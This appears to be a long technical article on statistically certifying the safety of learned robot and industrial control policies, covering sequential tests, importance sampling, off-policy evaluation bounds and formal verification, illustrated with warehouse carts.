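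A simulator records the exact distance between a cart and a person, but on the warehouse floor a camera system has to estimate it. If the system misses one violation in five, a controller with a true violation rate of 6.25% appears to have a rate of 5%. An upper bound of 5% from 45 runs with no detected violations therefore rises to 6.25% after correcting for the missed violations. The operators can estimate the miss rate by having people review a random sample of recordings.

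Supervised trials also need a rule for scoring runs that staff interrupt. The cautious rule is to count every interruption as a violation, because dropping interrupted runs from the count can make a dangerous controller look safe when the supervisor is alert.

### Stopping early

A fixed test plan can waste runs. If a controller has had ten violations in its first 30 deliveries, there is no reason to finish the other 102 runs of the longest plan. Stopping early to reject it cannot cause a false acceptance, although stopping early to accept a controller can.

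Suppose the operators start with the 45-run plan and see one violation. They continue to 77 runs, where one violation is allowed. If they see a second, they continue to 105 runs, and after a third, to 132. Each plan alone passes a controller at the 5% limit about 10% of the time. But such a controller has about a 20% chance of passing at one of the four checks, so the true error rate is about twice the stated δ. With enough checks, a controller just over the limit would almost certainly pass at some point.

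*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about tests that compare two robot policies. If a fixed-size test is inconclusive, the evaluator cannot add trials and rerun it without invalidating its guarantee.

A sequential test allows such checks by accounting for them in advance. One way to build it is through betting, which Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, explain for costs between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets that the policy's mean cost is below the limit. After each run with cost Y, the capital changes according to

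new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (τ − Y))

The stake λ can depend on earlier runs but not on the next one, and it must be small enough that the capital never becomes negative. If the true mean cost is at or above τ, the bets don't make money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The operators can therefore check after every run and accept the policy as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 10 for the carts.

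With a stake of 0.8, a clean delivery multiplies the capital by 1.04 and a violation multiplies it by 0.24. The controller passes after 59 clean runs, and each violation adds about 36 clean runs to that requirement. With one violation it needs 97 runs, compared with 77 under the fixed plan, because the betting test allows stopping at any time. With the largest permitted stake, a single violation loses all the capital and 45 clean runs are enough, so the zero-failure test is a special case of the betting test.

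Sequential testing can substantially reduce the number of trials, but the published savings come from comparing policies with each other, not from testing one policy against a fixed limit. The 2025 method from Snyder and colleagues needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), scores partial progress on a task instead of only success or failure. On data from more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones, its method needed up to 70% fewer evaluations than fixed-size tests. If the cart operators set their limit at "no worse than now", they could use such a method to compare the new policy with the current controller.

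*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that teams stopping early should report a confidence sequence, a bound that is valid at every sample size simultaneously, rather than the interval for a fixed sample.

Belzner and Wirsing also use their posterior probability to decide when to stop testing. After each run, their procedure accepts the policy if the probability that it is within the limit reaches the required confidence, and rejects it if the probability that it exceeds the limit does. For the carts, the procedure as published rejects every candidate after one run, whatever happens in it. The required confidence is 90%, and under the uniform prior the probability that the controller is unsafe is still 90.25% after one clean run. Requiring a minimum number of runs would fix that problem, but the rule would still check the posterior repeatedly, which can raise the chance of false acceptance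 in the same way as repeating a fixed-size test.

### Combining simulated and real runs

Simulated runs are cheap but possibly biased, and real runs are the reverse. Badithela and colleagues combine them by recreating each real trial in the simulator and measuring how far the two results differ. In its simplest form, their estimate is

mean of many simulated runs + mean of (real result − simulated result) over the paired runs

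Suppose the cart simulator gives a violation rate of 3% over 5,000 deliveries. The operators also run 200 real deliveries and recreate each one in simulation. The violation rate is 4.5% in the real runs and 3.5% in the simulated ones, so they add a correction of one percentage point to the 3%, giving a combined estimate of 4%. The safety test uses an upper confidence bound on this estimate, which must account for uncertainty in both the simulator's 3% rate and the correction.

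The method reduces the number of real trials needed when the simulator predicts which individual runs will go badly, because the differences between simulated and real results then vary less than the real results do. In tests on robot arms, it reduced the number of hardware trials by 20–25%. Badithela and colleagues also show a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The bound is still valid in that case, but it is no tighter than one from the real trials alone.

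### Harms too rare to count

The number of runs needed becomes impractically large when the acceptable failure rate is very low. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to road deaths. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

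Simulation makes it possible to run more trials, but rare failures still take many runs to observe. For a simulated four-legged robot with a failure rate of about 0.036%, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates that observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

One response is stress testing, which deliberately searches for failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs with random noise, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision probability with δ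 at 5%.

Warner and colleagues then tried two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose noise that causes collisions, with a higher reward for more probable noise. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on noise sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30% at each step, and retrains on those. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%. The failures from diffusion-based sampling were more varied and more probable than those from adaptive stress testing, which were mostly similar to each other. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the nine collisions found by diffusion-based sampling to the planner and classify the other four as physically unavoidable.

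These percentages measure how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash. A stress test can show that a failure is possible and help engineers fix it. But the failures it finds don't show that the failure rate exceeds the limit, and a search that finds none gives no upper bound on that rate.

Importance sampling turns deliberately dangerous tests back into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester runs rare conditions more often than they occur and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate:

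estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of the weights of the failed runs

The weight of a run is the probability of its conditions in ordinary use divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose a forklift reverses into the aisle in one delivery in 1,000, and the cart hits it 10% of the time. The true collision rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show no collision. The operators could instead use ordinary deliveries for half of their 1,000 runs and deliveries with a reversing forklift for the other half. They would see about 50 collisions, each with a weight of about 0.002. The estimate would be 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

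This method works only if the operators know which conditions are dangerous and how common they are. If forklifts reverse into the aisle twice as often as assumed, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. A single collision from an unexpected cause in the ordinary half of the test would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. If no such collision happens, the 500 ordinary runs only rule out unexpected causes with a combined rate above 0.6%. The method therefore greatly reduces the number of runs needed to measure a known hazard, but it hardly helps to rule out an unknown one.

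If the test rarely samples failures that are fairly likely in ordinary use, their weights become so large that the estimate is unreliable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Including some ordinary runs, as in the forklift example, limits how large the weights can get. When that limit is known, inequalities like Hoeffding's can turn the weighted results into a valid bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator with guarantees of this kind.

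### Training on the failures a test finds

The failures from a test are also useful training data, as long as the next test uses new runs. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build a training procedure around this idea. It starts with a small set of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable, under a simplified model of the robot. The procedure then repeats four steps:

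1. **Train on scenarios.** A scenario is a starting state with a sequence of disturbances. The algorithm makes random changes to the policy's parameters and moves towards the changes that do best on the hardest scenarios.
2. **Verify on new scenarios.** The simulator draws fresh scenarios at random and checks the safety constraints and a minimum reward.
3. **Feed back failures.** Any scenario in which the policy fails joins the training set. Training resumes, and verification later restarts from scratch.
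4. **Enlarge the region.** Once a policy passes, the procedure extends the set of starting states in one direction and tries again. If it finds no policy that passes, it returns to the last one that did.

The verification step uses 1% for both the failure rate and δ, which requires 459 clean runs under the zero-failure rule. The test has to restart from scratch after each failed attempt, because a policy trained on the failures from the last test would do well on those same scenarios. But each restart gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass, and Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for this.

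In tests on a cart that balances a pole and a small drone with four rotors, the verified regions were 6.14 and 224.04 times as large as the initial ones, respectively. If these factors refer to volume, as the paper's stated objective does, both regions grew by about 57% along each axis on average, and the drone's factor is larger because the drone has 12 state variables and the cart has four.

Four standard reinforcement learning methods failed verification everywhere. On the initial regions, they violated the constraints in about 3% to 14% of scenarios for the cart and 5% to 48% for the drone. The comparison is uneven because the new method used up to 1,000 processor cores, training for 2.5 hours on the cart and 14 hours on the drone, while the standard methods used a single core for about 4 and 10 hours.

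Curcio and colleagues compared their policies with the initial linear controller on real hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at the robot. In still air, a policy trained with added noise brought the cart to rest within 58 to 85 control steps (less than two seconds), while the linear controller took 953 to 1,000 steps. In the drone trials with the fan on, the linear controller failed and the learned policies completed the course. These trials measured settling time and tracking error, not how often violations occurred, so they don't show whether the 1% figure holds on real hardware.

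In another of their experiments, two drone policies from the first stage of training had passed verification on a smaller region, but neither completed the course in a more realistic simulator. The 1% guarantee applied only to the simulator and starting states used for verification.

### A learned certifier for industrial controllers

The tests so far judge each policy on its own runs. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to predict from a short search whether a policy is safe, and calibrate its predictions on hundreds of other policies. They designed the method for continuous industrial processes and tested it on simulators of a paper mill and a chemical plant (the public Tennessee Eastman benchmark).

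The requirement is similar to the one for the carts. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios, and the error allowance is 10%. The scenarios come from a stated mix of normal and stressful conditions, such as sensor noise and delays. The policy's score in each scenario combines its violation rate, worst-case costs and recovery time, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

The procedure has four steps.

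1. **Search near the failure boundary.** A statistical model estimates the policy's score across all conditions. The search picks conditions where the estimate is close to 0.8 or uncertain, and favours those that are common in the stated mix. It takes about 152 simulated runs per policy.
2. **Predict the risk.** A small neural network, the certifier, turns a summary of the search into a predicted risk between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues trained it on 200 policies.
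3. **Calibrate the prediction.** They applied the certifier to 500 other policies whose failure rates they had measured separately. Each policy that was really unsafe gets an error of 1 minus its predicted risk, and each safe one gets an error of 0. The calibration quantile q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors.
4. **Decide.** If the predicted risk plus q is at most 0.05, the policy goes into use. If the predicted risk alone is above 0.05, the procedure rejects the policy. In all other cases it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

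The calibration step is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how much to add to a new prediction. It requires the new policy to come from the same source as the calibration policies. A policy that a team picked because it looked best does not meet this condition.

Averaged over the two simulators, 4.4% of the policies that the procedure deployed were unsafe, at 88.6% coverage. For the best competing method in the main comparison, 8.6% were unsafe, at 79.8% coverage. With coverage fixed at 85%, the gap was smaller, with 4.8% unsafe for the procedure and 7.2% for its closest competitor.

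When operating conditions differ from the stated mix by 10%, the share of deployed policies that are unsafe rises to 7.2%. A 30% difference raises it to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with regular recalibration. Jang and colleagues say the guarantee holds only for the simulator and the stated conditions, and recommend recalibrating when these no longer match actual operation.

Coverage is the share of policies that get a definite decision, and a rejection counts as definite. A procedure could therefore have high coverage even if it rejected most good policies, and the paper does not report how many it rejected. The paper's "fallback burden" of 11.4% is 100% minus the coverage.

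The guarantee is also weaker than the headline result suggests. It limits to 10% the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed. The 4.4% is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe, which can be much higher than the probability the guarantee limits. If fewer than 10% of all policies were unsafe, deploying every policy would satisfy the guarantee.

The decision rule could also reject every policy, even with an accurate certifier. Predicted risk cannot be negative, so no policy can be deployed unless q is at most 0.05. This requires that at most 49 of the 500 calibration policies be unsafe and have a predicted risk below 95%. An accurate certifier could easily break this condition. It would give a policy that fails in 6% of scenarios a predicted risk of 6%, and that policy's error would be 0.94. With 50 such policies in the calibration set, the procedure would never deploy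 anything. The method evidently did deploy policies in the experiments, so the condition must have held there, but the paper does not report q.

Outside researchers can check only part of the evidence because the paper-mill simulator is proprietary, although Jang and colleagues describe a synthetic substitute that reproduces most of its failure boundary. They did not run any tests on a real plant.

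A simpler test might do as well. If each scenario takes one run, an operator could draw 132 scenarios from the stated mix and deploy the policy if it fails in at most three. A policy with a failure rate above the 5% limit would pass this test at most 10% of the time. The test would take fewer runs than the boundary search alone and wouldn't need a certifier or 500 calibration policies. The comparison of 14 methods didn't include this test, so the results don't show whether the certifier improves on it.

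## Testing the policy on logged data without running it

Simulation and supervised trials both require running the candidate policy, but sometimes no trusted simulator exists and a trial could do harm. A hospital cannot try an unproven dosing policy on patients to find out how many it injures, and a company that tests a bad advertising policy on its live website loses money during the test. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe such trials as expensive, risky, unethical or illegal, depending on the field.

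These organisations usually have logged data, which are records of runs made by an earlier policy. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new policy would perform. It works only because the earlier policy sometimes happened to take the actions the new one would take.

### Reweighting the logged runs

Suppose each delivery takes a cart through one crossing, where the controller either waits or goes. The baseline chooses at random and waits with probability 0.6, while the candidate would wait with probability 0.9. The operators have logged 1,000 deliveries under the baseline.

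| Action | Logged runs | Close passes | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 600 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Go | 400 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The baseline's violation rate is 7.2%, or 72 violations in 1,000 logged runs. Of these, 12 occurred in runs with a wait and 60 in runs without one. The candidate would wait 1.5 times as often as the baseline and skip the wait a quarter as often, so each run with a wait gets a weight of 1.5 and each run without one gets a weight of 0.25. The candidate's estimated violation rate is (12 × 1.5 + 60 × 0.25) ÷ 1,000, or 3.3%.

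The same idea extends to runs with many steps. The probability of a whole run is

Pr(run | policy) = Pr(first state) × the product over all steps of [ π(action | state) × Pr(next state | state, action) ]

Here π(action | state) is the probability that the policy chooses that action in that state. The other terms describe the environment, so they are the same for both policies and cancel when one divides the candidate's probability by the baseline's:

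w = Pr(run | candidate) ÷ Pr(run | baseline) = the product over all steps of [ π_candidate(action | state) ÷ π_baseline(action | state) ]

The operators can therefore calculate the weight w without a model of the warehouse. If S is any score for a run, its weighted average under the baseline is

Σ Pr(run | baseline) × w × S = Σ Pr(run | candidate) × S

The right side is the candidate's expected score. The estimate from n logged runs is the mean of w × S. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. The simulated tests used the same method, importance sampling, to correct for the extra forklifts, but here the weights apply to the policy's actions instead of the warehouse conditions.

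### What the log must satisfy

The calculation requires the probability with which the baseline chose each action. A computer can record these probabilities as it acts, but a doctor cannot, so an analyst has to estimate the doctor's probabilities from the records. Small errors multiply over a long run. If the baseline waits with probability 0.6 at each of 20 crossings and the analyst estimates 0.55, the weight of a run with 20 waits is 5.7 times too large. A doctor may also have acted on something nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked, and then no estimate based on the records can be right.

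The baseline must also have sometimes taken each action that the candidate might take. Many hand-written controllers always do the same thing in the same state, so their logs contain no evidence about alternatives. If the candidate always does the same thing in a given state, any logged run in which the baseline deviated from it even once has a weight of zero. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, recommend a learned model of the environment for such candidates. Operators who expect to test future controllers this way would need to make the baseline vary its actions now, where that is safe.

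Finally, the environment must stay the same. If the warehouse moved its shelves last month, older logs describe the old layout. Thomas and colleagues warn in their 2015 paper on policy improvement that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes. They add that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because users' behaviour changes.

As with direct runs, the data used to test a policy must not be used to choose it. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that nearly all the published interval methods it covers assume the policy was fixed in advance.

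### Why long runs need so much data

Now suppose each delivery passes 20 crossings, with the same probabilities at each. The candidate waits at all 20 in 0.9²⁰ of its runs, which is 12%. The baseline does so in 0.6²⁰ of its runs, or about one in 27,000. When such a run appears in the log, its weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325.

A log of 1,000 deliveries has a 96% chance of containing no such run, and therefore no direct evidence about 12% of what the candidate would do. If one appears, it adds 3.3 to an average that should be between 0 and 1. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because rare, large overestimates balance frequent underestimates.

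Most logged runs barely affect the estimate. A typical one has 12 waits and a weight of 0.002. Runs with at least 16 waits make up 5% of the log on average, but 96% of the runs the candidate policy would produce.

The average squared weight measures how much information is lost. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of logged runs by this average gives the number of direct runs that would be about as informative.

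| Crossings per run | Largest weight | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 58 | 24 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 583 |
| 40 | 11 million | 340,000 |

At 20 crossings, 100,000 logged runs are about as informative as 171 direct ones. The two policies differ no more at each crossing than they did in the one-step example, but the small differences multiply across all 20 crossings.

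A large possible weight also widens the confidence bound. If weights can reach 3,325 and δ is 5%, it takes about 41 billion logged runs to reduce the added term in Hoeffding's inequality to 0.02, compared with 3,745 runs of the policy itself.

Before looking at any outcomes, the operators can check for this problem by averaging the weights. The average should be about 1. In 59% of logs with 1,000 deliveries, no run has 19 or 20 waits, and the average weight in those logs is typically about 0.6. An average this low is a sign that the log lacks many of the runs that matter.

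### Three ways to compute the bound

The usual inequalities fail here because they allow for weights that are possible but almost never occur. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, solve this by truncating the weighted scores. They replace each weighted score above a threshold c with c itself, which can only lower the expected value. A lower bound on the truncated average is therefore also a lower bound on the true one. With one threshold for all runs, their bound is

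lower bound = mean of Y − 7c × ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) ÷ n )

Y is the smaller of w × S and the threshold c, and V is the sample variance of Y. A high threshold makes the second term large, while a low one discards too much of the score. The threshold must not depend on the runs used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it with a twentieth of the log and compute the bound from the rest.

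A test of this method used a simplified version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill within 20 steps. The test used 100,000 logged runs, with scores between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound on the average score |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
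| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
| Truncated inequality | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless because no score can be below zero. The truncated bound is close to the average, and it needs only the assumptions about the log and the independence of the runs.

The second method, Student's t-test, uses the same formula as before but subtracts the margin instead of adding it. When a few runs have enormous weights, its normality assumption may hold only if the log is very large.

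The third is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap. It draws n runs at random from the log, with replacement, and computes their average. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses a low percentile of the averages, adjusted for bias and skew, as the lower bound. The method assumes that the log is representative of the runs the baseline could have produced.

In their policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues compared the error rates of the three methods on simulated data. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a skewed gamma distribution, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and checked whether the bound was above the true mean. They repeated this 100,000 times.

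| Method | Extra assumption | Error rate (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated inequality | None | Zero in all trials |
| Student's t-test | The sample mean is normally distributed | Below 5% for small samples, approaching 5% for large ones |
| Bootstrap | The log is representative | About 5% at every sample size |

The truncated inequality is the most cautious and needs the most data. The bootstrap uses the whole error allowance and, according to Hanna and colleagues, can reduce the data needed by a factor of ten. But it meets δ only approximately, without a guarantee. Thomas and colleagues call a procedure "semi-safe" if it relies on the t-test or the bootstrap.

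The simulation is also a mild test. Thomas and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because its upper tail resembles that of weighted scores, but its standard deviation is only 0.7 times its mean, compared with 24 times for the weights in the 20-crossing example. The simulated error rates are therefore good evidence when runs are short or the policies are similar, but not for cases like the 20-crossing example.

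### Why the score should measure safety

All three methods put a lower bound on a score, but a safety check needs an upper bound on a cost. Weighting the costs and reversing the formulas to get that upper bound can hide harm.

Suppose that whenever a cart waits at all 20 crossings, it arrives during the shift change and comes too close to someone, and that no other run has a violation. The candidate's violation rate is then 12%, more than twice the limit. But 96% of logs with 1,000 deliveries contain no such run, so every cost in them is zero. The t-test and the bootstrap then both give an upper bound of 0%, and the candidate passes. Resampling cannot help, because it only draws runs that are already in the log.

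Truncation causes the same error even with unlimited data. With a threshold of 100, the dangerous runs add an average of only 100 ÷ 27,000 to the estimate, so the candidate appears to have a violation rate of about 0.4%.

The operators can fix this by scoring safety instead of harm. For the carts, the safety score S is 1 for a run without a violation and 0 otherwise. A cost between 0 and b becomes S = 1 − cost ÷ b. The operators compute a lower bound on the expected value of S and subtract it from 1 to get an upper bound on the violation rate. Missing runs and truncated weights now make the candidate look less safe than it is. In the example, the true expected value of S is 88%, so the truncated method passes the candidate with probability at most δ.

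The score must not be negative, because truncation reliably lowers the average only when the large values are positive. This condition also keeps the estimate from overrating actions that the baseline never took. The log contains no runs with those actions, so they contribute zero to the estimate, which is the lowest possible value. If the estimate measured harm instead, a contribution of zero would treat untried actions as harmless.

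This protection makes false rejection much more likely. Suppose the operators have 100,000 logged deliveries over 20 crossings, none with a violation. With δ at 10% and the best threshold, about 554, the lower bound on S averages 75%, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 25%. The candidate therefore fails the 5% limit. Passing would take about 2.2 million logged runs without a violation, compared with 45 direct ones.

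Operators can use fewer logged runs if they know the largest possible weight and the baseline sometimes takes each action that the candidate would. They can then weight the violations directly, without truncating, and add a margin that accounts for the largest weight. In the example, about 465,000 clean logged runs are enough. A clean log of 1,000 runs gives a bound far above 100%, so the candidate that fails during the shift change can no longer pass because evidence is missing.

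Less data is needed because violations are rare and add little variation, while safe runs are common and their weights vary widely. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) shows that, for a family of one-step problems, keeping only the weights of safe runs in the log multiplies the data requirement by about (1 − τ) ÷ τ. This factor is 19 for a limit of 5% and 99 for a limit of 1%. No analysis of the reduced log can avoid this increase, because the log no longer records which actions led to the failures.

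In their simulations, where the candidate's margin was always half the limit, halving the limit roughly doubled the data needed by methods that kept the failures or the action counts, and quadrupled it for the best method that kept neither. Bourigault and Bourigault show that also storing the sum of each candidate's weights and the sum of their squares is enough to recover the bound that needs less data. An organisation that stores summaries instead of full logs should therefore keep both sums.

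### Tighter estimates and their biases

A better estimator can reduce the variance before a bound is computed. The simplest improvement is step-wise importance sampling, which weights each reward or cost only by the actions that came before it. A close pass at the third crossing doesn't depend on later choices, so its weight is at most 1.5³, or about 3.4. This estimator is unbiased, but Jiang and Li note that its variance still typically grows exponentially with the length of the run.

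Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides the sum of the weighted scores by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of runs. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed scores, even when one weight is enormous, but biases it towards the baseline. With a single logged run, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's score, which measures the baseline. The bias disappears as the log grows.

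Hanna and colleagues point out that this bias is harmless in a test of whether the candidate is better than the baseline, since a worse candidate still appears no better. It is dangerous under an absolute limit when the baseline is safer than the candidate. If the baseline violates the distance rule in 2% of deliveries and the candidate in 8%, the candidate's estimated rate can fall below 5% when the log is small.

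A model-based estimator uses the log to learn how the environment responds to actions, then runs the candidate in the learned model. Its variance is low because it needs no weights, and it works even when the logging probabilities are unknown. But the model has little data on what happens after actions that are rare in the log, so its predictions for them may be wrong. If the environment is more complicated than the model can represent, collecting more data won't eliminate the resulting error.

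Hanna and colleagues derived a limit on this bias, but it depends on the largest possible total reward and is too loose to use as a correction. They also tested a deliberately unsuitable model on a task that involves steering an agent between cliffs. The lower bound settled too low, which would only have caused false rejections. They warn that a model with the opposite bias would be unsafe.

Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance sampling. For a single step, the estimate is

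mean of the model's predictions for the candidate + mean of w × (observed result − predicted result)

In the one-crossing example, suppose the model predicts a close pass in 3% of runs with a wait and 12% of runs without one. For the candidate, it then predicts 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12%, or 3.9%. The logged rates were 2% and 15%, so the correction is (600 × 1.5 × −0.01 + 400 × 0.25 × 0.03) ÷ 1,000, or −0.6 percentage points. The estimate is again 3.3%, although the model's predictions for runs with and without a wait were both wrong. Combining simulated and real runs for robot arms works the same way.

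This estimate is unbiased if the logging probabilities are known and the model comes from separate data. If the analyst also has to estimate the probabilities, the estimate is still approximately right in large samples when either the probabilities or the model is correct. A good model reduces the variance because the weights multiply only the model's errors, but Jiang and Li show that it cannot remove the variance caused by chance events in the environment, such as a person stepping into the aisle. The truncated inequality also doesn't carry over directly, because the estimate from a single run can be negative.

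| Estimator | Main advantage | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Needs no model | None if the conditions on the log hold |
| Weighted importance sampling | Much lower variance | Towards the baseline in small logs |
| Model-based | Lowest variance when the model is good | In either direction, and may never disappear |
| Doubly robust | Lower variance when the model is good | None with known logging probabilities and a separately trained model |

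Hanna and colleagues recommend the truncated inequality when safety must be guaranteed and there is enough data. When approximate bounds are acceptable and the quality of the model is unknown, they prefer a weighted version of the doubly robust estimator, which has the same bias towards the baseline as weighted importance sampling.

### How well the intervals hold in practice

A cautious bound can need a lot of data even for a harmless task, as the advertising study in Thomas and colleagues' off-policy evaluation paper shows. They used a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, with 20 decisions per user between two classes of advertisement. The new policy was 12% better, at 0.086 clicks per user compared with 0.0765 for the old one. With 2 million logged users, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803.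 Few hospitals could collect that much data, though a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day can do so in weeks.

More recent studies report coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have coverage of at least 95%. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests intervals on three simulated tasks and on hospital records of patients who received potassium. It proposes a method that adds synthetic runs from a learned model and uses the real log to correct the model's errors, much as a doubly robust estimator does. The table compares the widths of the 95% intervals from one experiment.

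| Task | True value | Importance sampling | Synthetic runs with correction | Synthetic runs without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −429 | 1,930 | 1,918 | 55 (missed the true value) |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) |
| Running robot | 1,976 | 282 | 282 | 152 (missed) |
| Potassium records | 0.746 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) |

Treating synthetic runs as real data gave narrow intervals that missed the true value in all four tasks, which makes them especially misleading in a safety check. The corrected intervals contained the true value every time, but only the sepsis interval was much narrower than the one from plain importance sampling. On the potassium records, the corrected interval was wider than the value being estimated. An ordinary doubly robust estimator did far worse on two tasks, where a badly fitted model produced intervals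 more than 10²¹ wide.

In experiments, coverage was 96–98% for the corrected method and 92–98% for a related method that estimates results from a given starting state. Each figure comes from only 25 or 50 repetitions, so the true coverage could be several points lower. A method with a true coverage of 90% would show coverage of at least 96% over 50 repetitions about one time in nine.

Coverage fell when the logging probabilities were wrong. In the inventory task, the baseline chose each of 11 actions about 9% of the time. When Mandyam and colleagues shifted ten of these probabilities by two percentage points, coverage fell from 96% to 82% for the corrected method and from 98% to 84% for the other method. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) found a related problem with estimated logging probabilities. Its new estimator was often more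 accurate than ordinary weighted importance sampling, but as conditions worsened, the coverage of its intervals fell faster than its accuracy.

The most accurate estimator does not necessarily have the most reliable interval. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared 95% bootstrap intervals on one-step decisions about who should receive a limited resource. The model-based estimates were better than those from importance weighting, but their intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time. Coverage was 95% for doubly robust estimates, 96% for importance sampling and 98% for its self-normalised version. The self-normalised intervals had high coverage because they were wide, typically 20% of the true value compared with 12% for the model-based ones. The problem of long runs does not arise here because each decision has only one step.

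Some methods predict the outcome of a single run, which may matter more than the average to a doctor with one patient. These methods also depend on the weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that conventional intervals missed the requested coverage, while a conformal method met it when the two policies overlapped enough. For runs with many steps, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) proves that how far coverage can fall short depends on the error in the estimated weights.

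These coverage figures don't directly give the rate of false acceptance. Coverage counts misses on both sides, while a safety test fails dangerously only when the true value is above the interval's upper end. A 95% interval whose misses all fall on that side has twice the one-sided error rate of one that splits them evenly. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, and an interval that works for an average reward may still fail for a rare harm that hardly appears in the log. Before relying on such a method, the operators could simulate logs for a controller just above their limit and count how often it passes.

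## Proving safety against a model of the system

Simulations, supervised trials and logs provide evidence from a sample of situations. Formal verification instead proves that a policy satisfies a safety property in every state of a chosen region, even if there are infinitely many. The result has no error allowance δ, because it does not depend on which runs were sampled.

The proof applies only to a model of the system, though. To prove that a cart never comes within half a metre of a person, the operators first have to write down how quickly the cart brakes and how people move. If the real floor is more slippery than the one in the model, the proof gives no guarantee for the real cart.

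Most of these proofs are also stricter than the 5% limit for the carts, because a policy fails if there is even one violating state in the region, however rarely the policy would reach it.

### Checking one decision at a time

The simplest proofs leave out the environment and cover only the policy's choice at a single moment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that measures distances with a laser sensor. A neural network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must never choose forward, even if the sensor readings are slightly wrong.

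An exact check has four steps:

1. **Define the region.** It contains every set of readings within a small distance of the ones that an obstacle straight ahead would produce.
2. **Negate the safety property.** The property is that a turning score is the highest, so the negation is y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂.
3. **Encode the network.** Each neuron computes a weighted sum z and typically outputs max(0, z). The encoding turns each neuron into a choice between two cases: z is negative and the output is 0, or z is not negative and the output is z.
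4. **Search for a solution.** A solver looks for readings in the region that satisfy all these constraints together.

If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, a specific set of readings that makes the robot drive into the obstacle. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds for every reading in the region.

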